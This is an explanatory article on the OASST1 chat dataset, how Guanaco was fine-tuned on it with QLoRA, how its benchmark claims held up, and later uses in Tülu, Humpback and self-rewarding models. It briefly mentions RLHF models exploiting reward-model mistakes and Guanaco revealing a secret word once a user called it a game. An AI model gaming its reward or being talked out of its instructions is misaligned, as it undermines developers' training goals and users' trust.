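# OASST1 in open fine-tuning: Guanaco, later models and the quality of the data

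## What is OASST1, and why did open developers want it?

OASST1 (OpenAssistant Conversations, release 1) is a collection of 161,443 chat messages in 35 languages. Volunteers wrote about 95% of them between January and April 2023, playing either the user or the assistant. Other volunteers then rated the messages and ranked competing answers. OpenAssistant, the project that collected the data, set out to build an open alternative to ChatGPT with LAION, a nonprofit that publishes free machine-learning datasets. The project released the data on 15 April 2023 under a licence that allows commercial use, and a month later another group used part of it to train the Guanaco chatbots.

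### What it takes to train an assistant

After pretraining, a language model has learned to continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions. Turning it into an assistant takes further training. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced OASST1, followed a training recipe from OpenAI researchers.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. People supply example conversations, and the model trains to reproduce the assistant's replies. The model also reads the prompts, but OpenAssistant's developers scored only its predictions of the replies.

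The second stage needs preference data, meaning records of which of several replies to the same prompt people preferred. An example reply shows a model only what to imitate. A preference also shows what a worse answer looks like. Developers use these records to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer swapped out so that it produces a single number, a score for the latest reply. For each pair of replies the training minimises

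loss = −log σ(score of the preferred reply − score of the other reply)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred reply leads by 2 points the loss is about 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points the loss is about 2.13, so training pushes preferred replies up and the others down. A prompt with K ranked replies gives K(K−1)/2 such pairs: one pair from two replies, six from four.

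The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The fine-tuned model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAssistant's version added a penalty for moving far from the original fine-tuned model, because a model trained too heavily to raise its score ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

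All of this depends on text that people wrote or judged. This data was expensive to collect, and the companies that paid for it often kept it private, so open developers in early 2023 made do with substitutes. LAION had assembled 43 million instructions, but roughly three quarters came from academic datasets, "where answers may be short, and the tasks are often artificial", as LAION put it in *The OIG Dataset*.

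The other substitute was ChatGPT. In March 2023 Stanford researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to make Alpaca. Many open projects copied the method, according to The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open source models*. The Vicuna chatbot used prompts from real people, but the replies it was trained on still came from ChatGPT.

Training on the output of OpenAI's models was cheap and worked up to a point, but it carried a legal risk. OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training models to write code, concluded that models built on such output were in practice unusable for commercial purposes, though it conceded that this depended on how one reads the terms. It also raised the technical objections that closed services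 change without warning, that imitation requires a stronger model to imitate, and that imitation can reinforce a model's habit of making things up. It counted OASST1 among the permissive alternatives.

OASST1 also appealed to developers because one download included two kinds of human data, replies and rankings. In *Open Assistant Release*, a post from the day of publication, the contributor Stanley (2023) offered the replies for supervised fine-tuning and the rankings for reward models.

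### One tree, two kinds of training data

The messages in OASST1 form trees. Suppose a volunteer writes the prompt "How do I keep basil alive indoors?" A second volunteer, playing the assistant, suggests a sunny windowsill and watering only when the soil feels dry. A third replies "Water it every day." Others rank the first reply above the second. Someone then asks, beneath the first reply, whether a north-facing window will do, and someone else answers that the plant will probably need a lamp.

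The prompt and everything that branches from it form a conversation tree. Any path downward from the prompt is a thread, which reads as an ordinary conversation even though several strangers may have written it. For supervised fine-tuning, a developer cuts the tree into threads. In the basil tree, one full thread contains the prompt, A, the follow-up and its answer, and the other contains the prompt and B. The developer can train on both, or keep only the best-ranked reply at each level, which discards B. Guanaco's developers kept only the best-ranked replies.

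The same tree also gives one preference pair, in which A is preferred to B as a reply to the basil question. The follow-up has only one reply, so it gives no pair.

Real trees are messier. The first one in the published training data opens with a question about monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Further down, someone asks which regulators should act against it. Two of the three replies discuss antitrust enforcement, but the third is about where to put some program code. Volunteers ranked that reply last, but it remains in a tree that the project counts as finished, so anyone who trains on every thread also trains on it.

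The website split the work into small tasks, so a volunteer could write one prompt, add one reply, or label or rank a few messages and then leave. Volunteers wrote so many opening prompts that the project had to hold a lottery to choose which ones would grow into conversation trees. The settings changed over time. By the time of the paper, the project aimed for nine messages per tree and at most five levels, with three people reviewing each reply and three ranking each set of answers.

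### Merging the rankings

Three people who rank the same replies often disagree, but training a reward model requires a single ranking. Köpf and colleagues combined the rankings using a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987.

Their example has three replies and three voters. Two voters rank them A>B>C and one ranks them B>A>C. The method first breaks the ballots into head-to-head contests:

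| Contest | Votes |
|---|---|
| A over C | 3 to 0 |
| B over C | 3 to 0 |
| A over B | 2 to 1 |

It then accepts the results one at a time, starting with the most lopsided. Here it accepts A over C and B over C first, then A over B. These results don't conflict, so the merged order is A, B, C.

Ranked pairs is useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Voters can collectively prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though each ballot is consistent. The method accepts majority results from strongest to weakest and skips any that would complete a cycle, so in this example it drops the weakest of the three.

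Each published reply carries only its place in the merged order, so a reply that won 2 to 1 looks the same as one that won 3 to 0. The loss given above also treats the two cases alike.

OpenAssistant's volunteers also mostly ranked replies written by other volunteers, whereas OpenAI's labellers ranked replies written by OpenAI's own model. No voting rule can fix this difference. Köpf and colleagues suspected that it partly explains why RLHF helped their models less consistently than it had helped OpenAI's.

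### How big it is, and what the licence allows

More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, producing 66,497 trees and 461,292 quality ratings on scales such as helpfulness, creativity and rudeness. However, 52,159 of the trees contain only an opening prompt that had not yet been drawn in the lottery. Köpf and colleagues counted 10,968 trees as complete, and these hold 92,365 messages, a little over half of the total.

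The file most people load is slightly smaller again, at 10,364 trees and 88,838 messages, because it leaves out spam and deleted messages. Almost all of it is ordinary prose. Muennighoff and colleagues found code in only 0.9% of the full dataset.

OpenAssistant's *oasst1* is licensed under Apache 2.0, according to its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Stanley had called the licence Creative Commons, apparently by mistake. Apache 2.0 lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute the data or build a commercial product on it, as long as they include the licence and its notices when they redistribute.

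That permission covers only the data. OpenAssistant released one chatbot, built on the open model Pythia, for any use, including commercial use. It could release its larger chatbot only for research, because that one was built on LLaMA and Meta's restrictions applied. The developers advised people to use all their models only for academic research, since the models might behave unsafely.

### Who wrote it

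A few very active users contributed a large share of the messages. Köpf and colleagues warned that the dataset probably over-represents these users' values and interests. This is a concern because the data is meant to teach a model what people prefer.

Information about the contributors comes from a survey that the project announced on its Discord server. Of the 270 people who answered, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The paper's discussion of limitations applies these figures to "the annotators" in general. The survey can't support that, because it reached only about 2% of the volunteers and, as the authors acknowledged, favoured people who were active on Discord at the time. The best guess is still that a large majority of the contributors were young men.

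Moderation filtered out some of the worst material. The OASST1 team ran Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, on 3,422 deleted and 71,359 retained messages. Deleted messages averaged 1.39% on its scale for sexually explicit content, compared with 0.18% for retained ones. Both averages are low, partly because moderators also removed messages for bad grammar or factual errors, and because deleting a message also deletes every reply beneath it.

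### How much of it is human

OASST1's appeal depended on people having written it, but the project collected it when ChatGPT had just become popular. Volunteers earned points for their contributions and climbed public leaderboards. Replies that others ranked highly earned more points, so volunteers had an incentive to let ChatGPT write for them.

The guidelines prohibited copying text from other sources "without editing", and named ChatGPT in bold. Moderators banned people they caught doing this and deleted their contributions. The team also searched for telltale phrases, such as "as a large language model", and removed messages containing them. Köpf and colleagues acknowledged that these measures "cannot remove all ChatGPT-generated content" and that users of the data might need to filter it further.

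Further filtering is difficult because the same guidelines told volunteers to warn users that "as a language model" the assistant could be wrong about medicine, law and other risky subjects. A volunteer following the rules could therefore write the same phrase that identifies ChatGPT's text elsewhere. Searching OASST1 for such phrases will flag some volunteers who wrote their own answers, and it will miss anyone who pasted an answer from ChatGPT and removed the boilerplate.

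Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much ChatGPT text remains in OASST1, and research on other online work offers little guidance. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), a study of paid survey workers, reports published estimates of AI assistance from 0% to 35%, most of them from single studies that are hard to compare. OASST1's contributors were unpaid and wrote within months of ChatGPT's launch, so the share could be near either end of that range or outside it. The share matters for the licence as well as for the label "human", because the project could not remove OpenAI's terms from text that its volunteers had pasted in.

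The messages that the project itself labelled as synthetic are a separate and much smaller worry. The full dataset contains 8,576 of them, alongside 152,867 that people submitted. The sample record in the dataset's documentation lists an early OpenAssistant model as the writer. These messages appear to be absent from the standard training file, where every message is labelled "not synthetic", so a developer who used that file would not have trained on them.

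### The end of the project and OASST2

OpenAssistant continued collecting data briefly after the April release. On 24 October 2023 its founder, Yannic Kilcher, announced in a video that the project was shutting down. Willison's summary in *OpenAssistant is Completed* was that the project could call itself a success because other teams had used the dataset, and that it could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and moderation.

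The last messages arrived in early November and went into a second release, OASST2, which LAION describes as the final one. It is also licensed under Apache 2.0. OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* lists 13,854 finished trees with 135,174 messages, about 50% more messages than the equivalent OASST1 file. The full export, which includes lone prompts and abandoned trees, has 70,642 trees and 208,584 messages.

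## How was Guanaco made from OASST1, and how good was it?

Guanaco is a family of four chatbots, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Researchers at the University of Washington made them in May 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA models on a selection from OASST1. *QLORA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) used them to demonstrate a new training method, which let the team fine-tune the largest model in a day on a single graphics processor (GPU). The team reported that this model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a set of 80 prompts. In tests over the following months, it did clearly worse than ChatGPT. An unrelated model and dataset by a Hugging Face user called JosephusCheung are also named Guanaco.

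### How QLoRA works

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight in a model. For each weight, the GPU has to hold the weight, its gradient (which way to change it, and how strongly) and some running averages used by the training algorithm. For LLaMA 65B, Dettmers and colleagues put the total at more than 780 GB, or about 12 bytes per parameter. QLoRA reduced the memory needed to less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional GPU.

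QLoRA builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an older technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a pair of small matrices beside them. QLoRA also compresses the original weights to 4 bits each. It splits them into blocks of 64, divides each block by its largest absolute value so that every weight lies between −1 and 1, and replaces each result with the nearest of 16 fixed values. For example, if the largest weight in a block is 0.08, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.25 after the division and is stored as the nearest fixed value, 0.246. Multiplying that by 0.08 gives back 0.0197. The fixed values are closer together near zero because most pretrained weights are small. In the team's tests, models using an ordinary 4-bit number format scored about one percentage point lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, than models using these values.

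Processors don't multiply in this 4-bit format, so QLoRA converts each matrix back to 16-bit numbers whenever a layer needs it. The output of a layer is then

Y = X · dequant(W) + s · X · L₁ · L₂

where X is the layer's input, W is the frozen 4-bit matrix, dequant is the conversion to 16 bits, L₁ and L₂ are the small trained matrices, and s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has h rows and o columns, L₁ has h rows and r columns, and L₂ has r rows and o columns. Guanaco used r = 64. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W would hold 67 million weights and the two small matrices about one million between them.

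During training, the error signal passes back through the frozen weights to L₁ and L₂, and only those two change. The frozen weights therefore need no stored gradients or running averages, which accounts for most of the memory saving.

QLoRA saves the rest of the memory with two smaller tricks. Every block of 64 weights needs its own scaling number, which adds half a bit per weight. QLoRA compresses these numbers too, saving about 3 GB on the 65B model. It can also move the running averages into the computer's ordinary memory when a long conversation fills the GPU. The 33B model takes up 24.7 GB, so it needs this second trick to train on a 24 GB consumer card.

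LoRA users had usually attached the small matrices to only two of the projections in each attention layer. When Dettmers and colleagues did this with LLaMA 7B, the model performed worse than it did with full fine-tuning. Attaching the matrices to every linear layer closed the gap, while changing their rank, r, made no difference.

### From trees to training examples

The team kept only the top-ranked reply at each level, so a tree with dozens of messages could shrink to a single conversation. The final paper and the card for the team's published file both list 9,846 examples, while an earlier version of the paper listed 9,209. Either figure is slightly less than one example per tree in the standard OASST1 file.

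Dettmers and colleagues made no other use of the rankings. They trained no reward model and did no RLHF, so Guanaco never learned from the replies that OASST1's volunteers had ranked lower.

Guanaco's training loss covered the whole conversation, including the user's messages, whereas OpenAssistant had computed the loss only on the assistant's replies. Including the user's messages may have been a small mistake. On four other datasets, the team found that training on the answers alone gave an average MMLU score of 38.6, against 37.5 for training on both instructions and answers. They didn't repeat the comparison on OASST1 or check its effect on chat.

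All four models trained for 1,875 steps of 16 examples each, or 30,000 examples in total, which is about three passes through the data (3.3 on the older count). The settings capped each conversation at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models were not trained on the end of longer threads. Training took under 12 hours for the 33B model on a consumer GPU and 24 hours for the 65B model on a professional one.

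The team released only the small matrices, under Apache 2.0. *Guanaco Models Based on LLaMA*, the model card, states that Meta's restrictions on LLaMA still apply to anyone who uses the matrices.

### First on one test, middling on another

Dettmers and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA on seven other datasets and compared the results on the Vicuna benchmark. For each of its 80 prompts, GPT-4 scored ChatGPT's reply and the model's side by side, each out of ten. The team reported each model's score as a percentage of ChatGPT's. Guanaco scored 99.3% at 65B, 97.8% at 33B, 90.4% at 13B and 87.0% at 7B.

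The 13B models allow the widest comparison, because the team gave the Vicuna benchmark to all eight versions at that size.

| Training data, LLaMA 13B | Examples | Vicuna benchmark | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 top replies (Guanaco) | 9,846 | 90.4% | 46.4 |
| Alpaca | 51,942 | 69.4% | 47.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 62.5% | 44.6 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 240,670 | 60.5% | 48.1 |
| Chip2 | 210,289 | 59.5% | 41.6 |
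| LongForm | 23,700 | 53.6% | 43.2 |
| Self-Instruct | 82,612 | 49.1% | 33.3 |
| FLAN v2 | about 450,000 (a sample) | 47.0% | 51.4 |
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 46.9 |

Guanaco won the chat test by 21 points with the smallest of the eight datasets. On MMLU it scored slightly below the LLaMA model it started from. It also lost about a point at 33B and 65B, but gained 1.5 at 7B. So OASST1 changed how LLaMA answered people without improving its exam performance much. FLAN v2, a collection of 1,836 mostly academic tasks rewritten as instructions, came first on MMLU and last on chat.

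### Was it the quality of the data?

From these results, Dettmers and colleagues concluded that "data quality is far more important than dataset size", and contrasted OASST1's 9,000 examples with FLAN v2's 450,000. But those figures overstate the difference in how much data the models were trained on. The paper's settings for FLAN v2 come to 160,000 examples at every model size, so no FLAN model can have been trained on much more than a third of the dataset. Guanaco was trained on 30,000 examples, counting repeats, which is about a fifth as many.

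The same settings capped replies at 128 tokens for FLAN v2, Alpaca and most of the other datasets, while OASST1 conversations could run to 512. A model trained on truncated replies will probably write short ones, and GPT-4 as a judge tends to favour long ones. In *AlpacaEval*, a later benchmark, the GPT-4 judge preferred the longer reply 68% of the time when the lengths clearly differed. The cap can't explain all of the results, though, because HH-RLHF and LongForm had much looser limits and still finished behind Alpaca.

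The team tested the effect of dataset size in one experiment, training on 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 examples from each of Chip2, Unnatural Instructions and FLAN v2 for one, two or three passes. Tripling the data raised the average MMLU score from 39.3 to 40.0, while switching from Chip2 to FLAN v2 raised it from about 34.5 to 44.1. For those three datasets, the choice of dataset affected the score far more than the number of examples.

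But the experiment didn't include OASST1. Its smallest sample was five times the size of Guanaco's training data, and its only test was MMLU, on which models trained on OASST1 had unremarkable scores. The results don't show whether a chatbot trained on 2,000 OASST1 threads would have been as good as Guanaco, or whether one trained on 50,000 would have been better.

FLAN v2 also ranks first on one test and last on another, which makes "quality" a strange word for the difference between datasets. Elsewhere in the same paper, Dettmers and colleagues write that "dataset suitability matters more than size for a given task", and they note that FLAN v2 resembles MMLU. The results support this version of the claim much better. OASST1 consists of people asking an assistant for help and getting full answers, and the Vicuna benchmark tests the same kind of exchange.

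Even suitability leaves something out, because the OpenAssistant project had trained its own LLaMA 33B chatbot on OASST1, with RLHF, and that model scored only 78.1% on the Vicuna benchmark. Guanaco 33B scored 97.8%. Both started from LLaMA 33B and drew on the same collection, so the way of selecting and training on the data must have made a difference too, at least on this test. (Earlier versions of the paper gave OpenAssistant's model 94.9%, having repeated Vicuna 13B's row by mistake. The final version corrects it.)

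### Was Guanaco level with ChatGPT?

The 99.3% figure is an average over both orders of the two replies. When Guanaco 65B's reply came first, GPT-4 gave it 101.9% of ChatGPT's score, and when ChatGPT's came first, the figure fell to 96.7%. Averaging removes most of this order bias, but with only 80 prompts, the 95% margin of error was still 4.4 points. Vicuna 13B scored 94.9% with a similar margin, so the benchmark could barely distinguish Guanaco 65B from ChatGPT or Vicuna 13B.

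Dettmers and colleagues recommended comparing models head to head instead. Judges picked the better of two replies, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time.

| Model | Human raters, 80 Vicuna prompts | GPT-4, same 80 prompts | GPT-4, 953 OASST1 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1348 | 1294 |
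| Guanaco 65B | 1023 | 1022 | 1008 |
| Guanaco 7B | 1010 | 879 | 860 |
| Guanaco 33B | 1009 | 992 | 1002 |
| Vicuna 13B | 984 | 974 | 936 |
| Guanaco 13B | 975 | 913 | 885 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 966 | 1015 |
| Bard (Google) | 909 | 902 | – |

The human ratings favor Guanaco, but the 7B model's result makes them hard to trust. Raters recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk put the 7B model level with the 33B model and well above ChatGPT, while GPT-4, judging the same prompts, put it last. If the human ratings prove that Guanaco 65B beat ChatGPT, they also prove that a model small enough for a phone beat it, and few people would accept that.

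The judges agreed only modestly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.42 among the human raters and 0.25 between GPT-4 and the human majority. GPT-4 also rated its own replies far higher than people did. When the researchers themselves compared replies from ChatGPT and Guanaco 65B, they often disagreed about which was better.

The larger test used 953 user messages from the OASST1 validation set. ChatGPT finished 7 points ahead of Guanaco 65B, which corresponds to winning about 51% of the time. That is practically a tie, but Guanaco had an advantage because it was trained on conversations from the same volunteers. The team reports the 99.3% figure in its abstract and then warns that "current chatbot benchmarks are not trustworthy".

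Their hand-picked examples show what a single score can hide. Guanaco 65B corrected a user who assumed the earth was flat, but it named the wrong singer for an obscure song with complete confidence. Told to keep a secret word, it refused a direct request and then gave the word away when the user called it a game. Mathematics was its worst subject. Asked to factorise 1833, it called the number prime and then offered factors anyway. (Dettmers and colleagues give the right answer as 3 × 17 × 43, which is 2,193. It is 3 × 13 × 47.)

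### What later tests found

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) came out in June, a month after Guanaco. LMSYS, the research group behind Vicuna, had written a harder test called MT-Bench. It also has 80 questions, including some on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but each has a follow-up. GPT-4 marks each answer out of ten. LMSYS also ran Chatbot Arena, where members of the public put their own questions to chatbots and vote for the better answer.

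| Test | Guanaco 33B | Guanaco 65B | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, June 2023 | 6.53 | 6.41 | 7.94 |
| AlpacaEval | – | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, June 2023 | 1065 | – | 1130 |
| Chatbot Arena, November 2023 | 1021 | – | 1103 |

On MT-Bench, Guanaco 33B and 65B each scored a little over 80% of ChatGPT's score, and the larger model did no better than the smaller one. Guanaco 33B trailed ChatGPT on first questions, averaging 6.88 against 8.08, and by more on follow-ups, averaging 6.18 against 7.81.

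A likelier explanation than an improvement in ChatGPT is that the Vicuna prompts were too easy to show the difference between the models. Guanaco's developers had compared it with ChatGPT's outputs from March 2023, and *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists the same MT-Bench score of 7.94 for the March version of GPT-3.5-turbo.

Public votes gave a similar result. In June, the Arena ratings implied that ChatGPT would beat Guanaco 33B about 59% of the time. By November, that had risen to about 62%, according to a copy of the table published as *leaderboard table 20231116* (2023), and Guanaco 33B had the same rating as Meta's much smaller 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

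AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's reply to that of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Guanaco 65B won 71.8% of these comparisons, within the margin of error of Vicuna 13B's 70.4%. It also scored higher than OpenAssistant's own RLHF model, which *XGen-7B Technical Report* (2023) lists at 66.5%. That lead is much smaller than the 20 points on the Vicuna benchmark, even though Guanaco now had nearly twice the parameters. On MT-Bench, another OpenAssistant model with about 30 billion parameters tied with Guanaco 65B at 6.41. The Vicuna benchmark therefore probably exaggerated any advantage Guanaco's recipe had over OpenAssistant's.

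### Did QLoRA hold Guanaco back?

Dettmers and colleagues reported that QLoRA matched full fine-tuning, but they tested this directly only on models of up to about 3 billion parameters. For LLaMA, they compared QLoRA with 16-bit LoRA, and the average MMLU scores were 53.1 for QLoRA and 53.0 for LoRA. They acknowledged that they lacked the resources to compare QLoRA with full fine-tuning at 33B and 65B, and they never compared the two methods on chat.

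Ivison and colleagues compared QLoRA with full fine-tuning by training Llama 2 models of several sizes on the same mixture of 326,154 examples. QLoRA trailed full fine-tuning by an average of 10% across their tests at the smallest size and 3% at the largest. On open-ended writing tests such as AlpacaEval, the average gap was 20%, which is worrying because Guanaco was really good only at open-ended answers.

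The size of the dataset may explain the loss. In *LoRA Without Regret*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on newer models, using the best learning rate they found for each. Like Dettmers and colleagues, they found that LoRA works best when applied to all layers. It matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets but fell behind when there was more data than its small matrices could absorb. Ivison and colleagues' mixture had 33 times as many examples as Guanaco's, so it was much more likely to hit this limit. However, the Thinking Machines researchers tested LoRA without 4-bit compression, and for supervised fine-tuning they measured how well models predicted text instead of asking judges to compare replies.

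More recent work suggests that the compression itself does little harm. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports scores of 74.69 for QLoRA and 74.80 for 16-bit LoRA on the small model phi-1.5, though on Llama-3.2-3B every 4-bit method scored 0.5 to 2.3 points lower than 16-bit LoRA. In *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026), QLoRA came within a point of 16-bit fine-tuning on exact-match accuracy for three small models. In the same experiments, however, merging the trained matrices into the 4-bit weights, so that the whole model runs in 4 bits, cut accuracy to zero. *Resource-Efficient & Effective Code Summarization* (2025) found that QLoRA outperformed full fine-tuning of a 1.3B model on one narrow task, summarising code.

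All the models in these newer 4-bit comparisons are smaller than the smallest Guanaco. Models with equal scores can also differ internally. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods leave very different structure in the weights. Fully fine-tuning LLaMA on Guanaco's 9,846 threads would settle whether QLoRA made Guanaco worse, but none of these studies did that. Because the dataset was so small and every layer had LoRA matrices, QLoRA probably lowered Guanaco's quality only slightly, and a bigger training budget alone would not have closed the gap with ChatGPT.

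## Who else trained on OASST1, and in which languages?

After Guanaco, some developers trained chat models mainly on OASST1, while others mixed its conversations into much larger datasets. Researchers at Meta started with 3,200 of its replies to train models that then generated most of their own training data. OASST1 is mostly in English and Spanish, and experiments with its other languages suggest that a chatbot's fine-tuning data needs to include surprisingly few languages.

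### Chat models and the Guanaco file

In *Discussion tracking new models trained on OpenAssistant/oasst1*, an automated Hugging Face account called Librarian Bot lists more than 100 uploads of models trained on OASST1. That number overstates the uptake, because about 70 come from one project and many of the others are compressed copies of the same few models. The notices give only the models' names, so they don't show how much of OASST1 went into each one.

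H2O.ai's h2oGPT series includes chat models built on Falcon, an open base model. Their names contain either "oasst1-en" or "oasst1-multilang", so the company apparently trained separate versions on the English conversations and on several languages. The project with about 70 entries is Archangel, from Contextual AI. Its model names combine seven base models, from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, with different training methods, including the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAssistant had used. Archangel looks more like a comparison of methods than an attempt to build one good chatbot. Most of those methods need preference data, so it probably used the rankings that Guanaco's developers had left aside.

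Many people who wanted a quick chatbot used Guanaco's training data instead of the original OASST1 file. OpenAssistant's file is a table with one message per row, so a developer has to rebuild the conversation trees and split them into threads before training. The Guanaco file already had one finished conversation per row, with labels showing who was speaking. It was also small. In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on samples of it, and each run took about eight hours on two consumer graphics cards. The file's format and size made it a convenient default for tutorials.

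OpenAssistant (2023) later released its own file in the same style, with 12,947 training threads and 680 validation threads. The project exported it from its live database on 25 August 2023, so it is about a third larger than Guanaco's training data and probably includes conversations from after the April release. A model trained on this file was therefore not strictly trained on OASST1.

### A shrinking share of larger mixtures

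The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, has used OASST1 in several generations of its Tülu chat models. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) describes two training mixtures for the first generation, one made of human-written datasets and another that added data from OpenAI's models to them. Both contained the same 34,795 OASST1 examples. That is more than three per finished tree, so the team must have kept several threads from many trees.

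| Mixture | OASST1 examples | All examples | OASST1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 1, human-written data | 34,795 | about 250,000 | 14% |
| Tülu 1, human and GPT data | 34,795 | 490,445 | 7% |
| Tülu 2 | 7,708 | 326,154 | 2% |

OASST1 made up more of the human-written mixture than its number of examples suggests. The model trained only on the replies, which averaged 212 tokens in OASST1 and 31 in FLAN v2. Multiplying the number of examples by the average reply length suggests that OASST1 supplied roughly half of the reply text. In the larger mixture, its share was well under a tenth because the ShareGPT conversations were longer and more numerous.

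For Tülu 2, Ivison and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring path through each conversation tree. They used the volunteers' quality ratings, whereas Guanaco's developers had chosen replies by rank. The Tülu 2 team also allowed conversations of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for Guanaco, partly to avoid cutting off long examples from OASST1 and ShareGPT. It removed examples that mentioned other AI systems, including Open Assistant, because these could contradict what the team had written about Tülu's identity.

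Ai2 cut OASST1 from 34,795 to 7,708 examples while shrinking the whole mixture to save computing costs, so the cut doesn't necessarily mean that it had lost faith in the dataset. It also halved FLAN v2, and it dropped Dolly completely because of poor results.

The public training mixture for *Tulu 3* (2024) still includes OASST1 conversations. According to *Tülu 3*, an Interconnects newsletter post by one of the developers, the preference data covered more than 300,000 prompts, about 30% as many as the supervised fine-tuning data. That puts the fine-tuning mixture at around a million examples. One thread from every finished OASST1 tree would make up about 1% of it.

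Ai2's priorities have since moved further from what OASST1 offers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Dolci, a new collection for Ai2's Olmo 3 models that includes long synthetic reasoning traces, examples of models calling software functions, and problems whose answers a program can check. OASST1's volunteers wrote ordinary conversations, which can supply only the general-chat part of such a mixture.

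### Seed data for instruction backtranslation

Researchers at Meta used only a small amount of OASST1 in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023). They started from the observation that the web is full of good answers to questions nobody has written down, such as a gardening site's explanation of how to prune basil. If a model can write the missing question, the passage becomes a training example with a human-written answer.

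The team took 3,200 English replies from OASST1, using only the first exchange in each tree and only replies that the volunteers had ranked top. The method then went as follows:

1. Train LLaMA on the 3,200 examples in reverse, so that it reads a reply and predicts the prompt. This "backward" model might read the basil passage and write "How should I prune basil?"
2. Run the backward model on about 502,000 passages from a web collection, giving each one a candidate prompt.
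3. Train another copy of LLaMA on the 3,200 examples in the usual direction, and ask it to score each new pair out of five.
4. Train a better model on the original examples plus the highest-scoring pairs.
5. Use that model to score all the pairs again, and train the final model on its selection.

The final selection contained 41,821 pairs, about one in twelve. During training, the team added an instruction to the OASST1 examples to answer in the style of an AI assistant, and another to the web examples to answer with knowledge from a web search. This let the model learn from web pages without always copying their style.

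On AlpacaEval, the resulting model, Humpback, beat text-davinci-003 more often than Guanaco did at both sizes where the team compared them.

| Model size | Humpback | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|
| 33B | 79.8% | 66.0% |
| 65B | 83.7% | 71.8% |

Humpback used about a third as many human-written conversations as Guanaco. Its selected web passages averaged 1,663 characters, compared with 1,072 for the OASST1 replies. GPT-4 tends to rate long replies higher, which may account for some of Humpback's gain, although human raters also preferred Humpback 65B to Guanaco 65B.

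The scoring step was essential, because adding more web pairs without selecting them brought no improvement. The OASST1 examples also remained useful after the initial stage. The selected web pairs alone did no better than OASST1 alone, and the large gains came from combining the two. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learns from OASST1 how an assistant should answer, while the web pairs add variety.

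*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) later built on the same steps of writing prompts for web text and filtering the results.

### Seed data for a model that judges itself

Five months after Humpback, another Meta team published *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Unlike Humpback, it used no web pages. The team started with 3,200 OASST1 examples, chosen in the same way as Humpback's, then had Llama 2 70B write replies, score them and train on its own scores.

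The team used OASST1's rankings to teach the model to judge replies. The rankings don't include scores out of five or reasons, so a version of Llama 2 trained on the 3,200 examples wrote both for each ranked reply. The team kept these judgements only when the scores put the replies in the same order as the volunteers had. It also discarded some judgements with the most common scores, because the model gave so many replies a 4. This left 1,630 judging examples for training and 541 for testing.

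After training on both sets, the model went through two rounds of self-improvement. In each round it wrote four replies to every new prompt and scored each reply three times. The team averaged the scores, paired the best reply with the worst, and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The two rounds used 3,964 and 6,942 pairs.

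| Stage | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Agreement with OASST1 rankings |
|---|---|---|
| OASST1 examples only | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The agreement column shows how often the model ranked two replies in the same order as the volunteers. A model trained only on the 3,200 replies reached 65.1%, so the judging examples made a much bigger difference than the later rounds. AlpacaEval 2.0 is harder than the original because it compares models with GPT-4 Turbo instead of text-davinci-003. Guanaco 65B won 6.9% of those comparisons.

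The model's replies more than doubled in average length over the two rounds, and the researchers acknowledged that this may have contributed to the gain in wins. They also judged replies to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found the same improvement.

On MT-Bench, the model's average score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose only from 3.8 to 4.2 out of ten, while its average for the other categories rose from 8.6 to 9.1. Yuan and colleagues attributed the small gain in mathematics, coding and reasoning to the OASST1 prompts, which contain few reasoning tasks.

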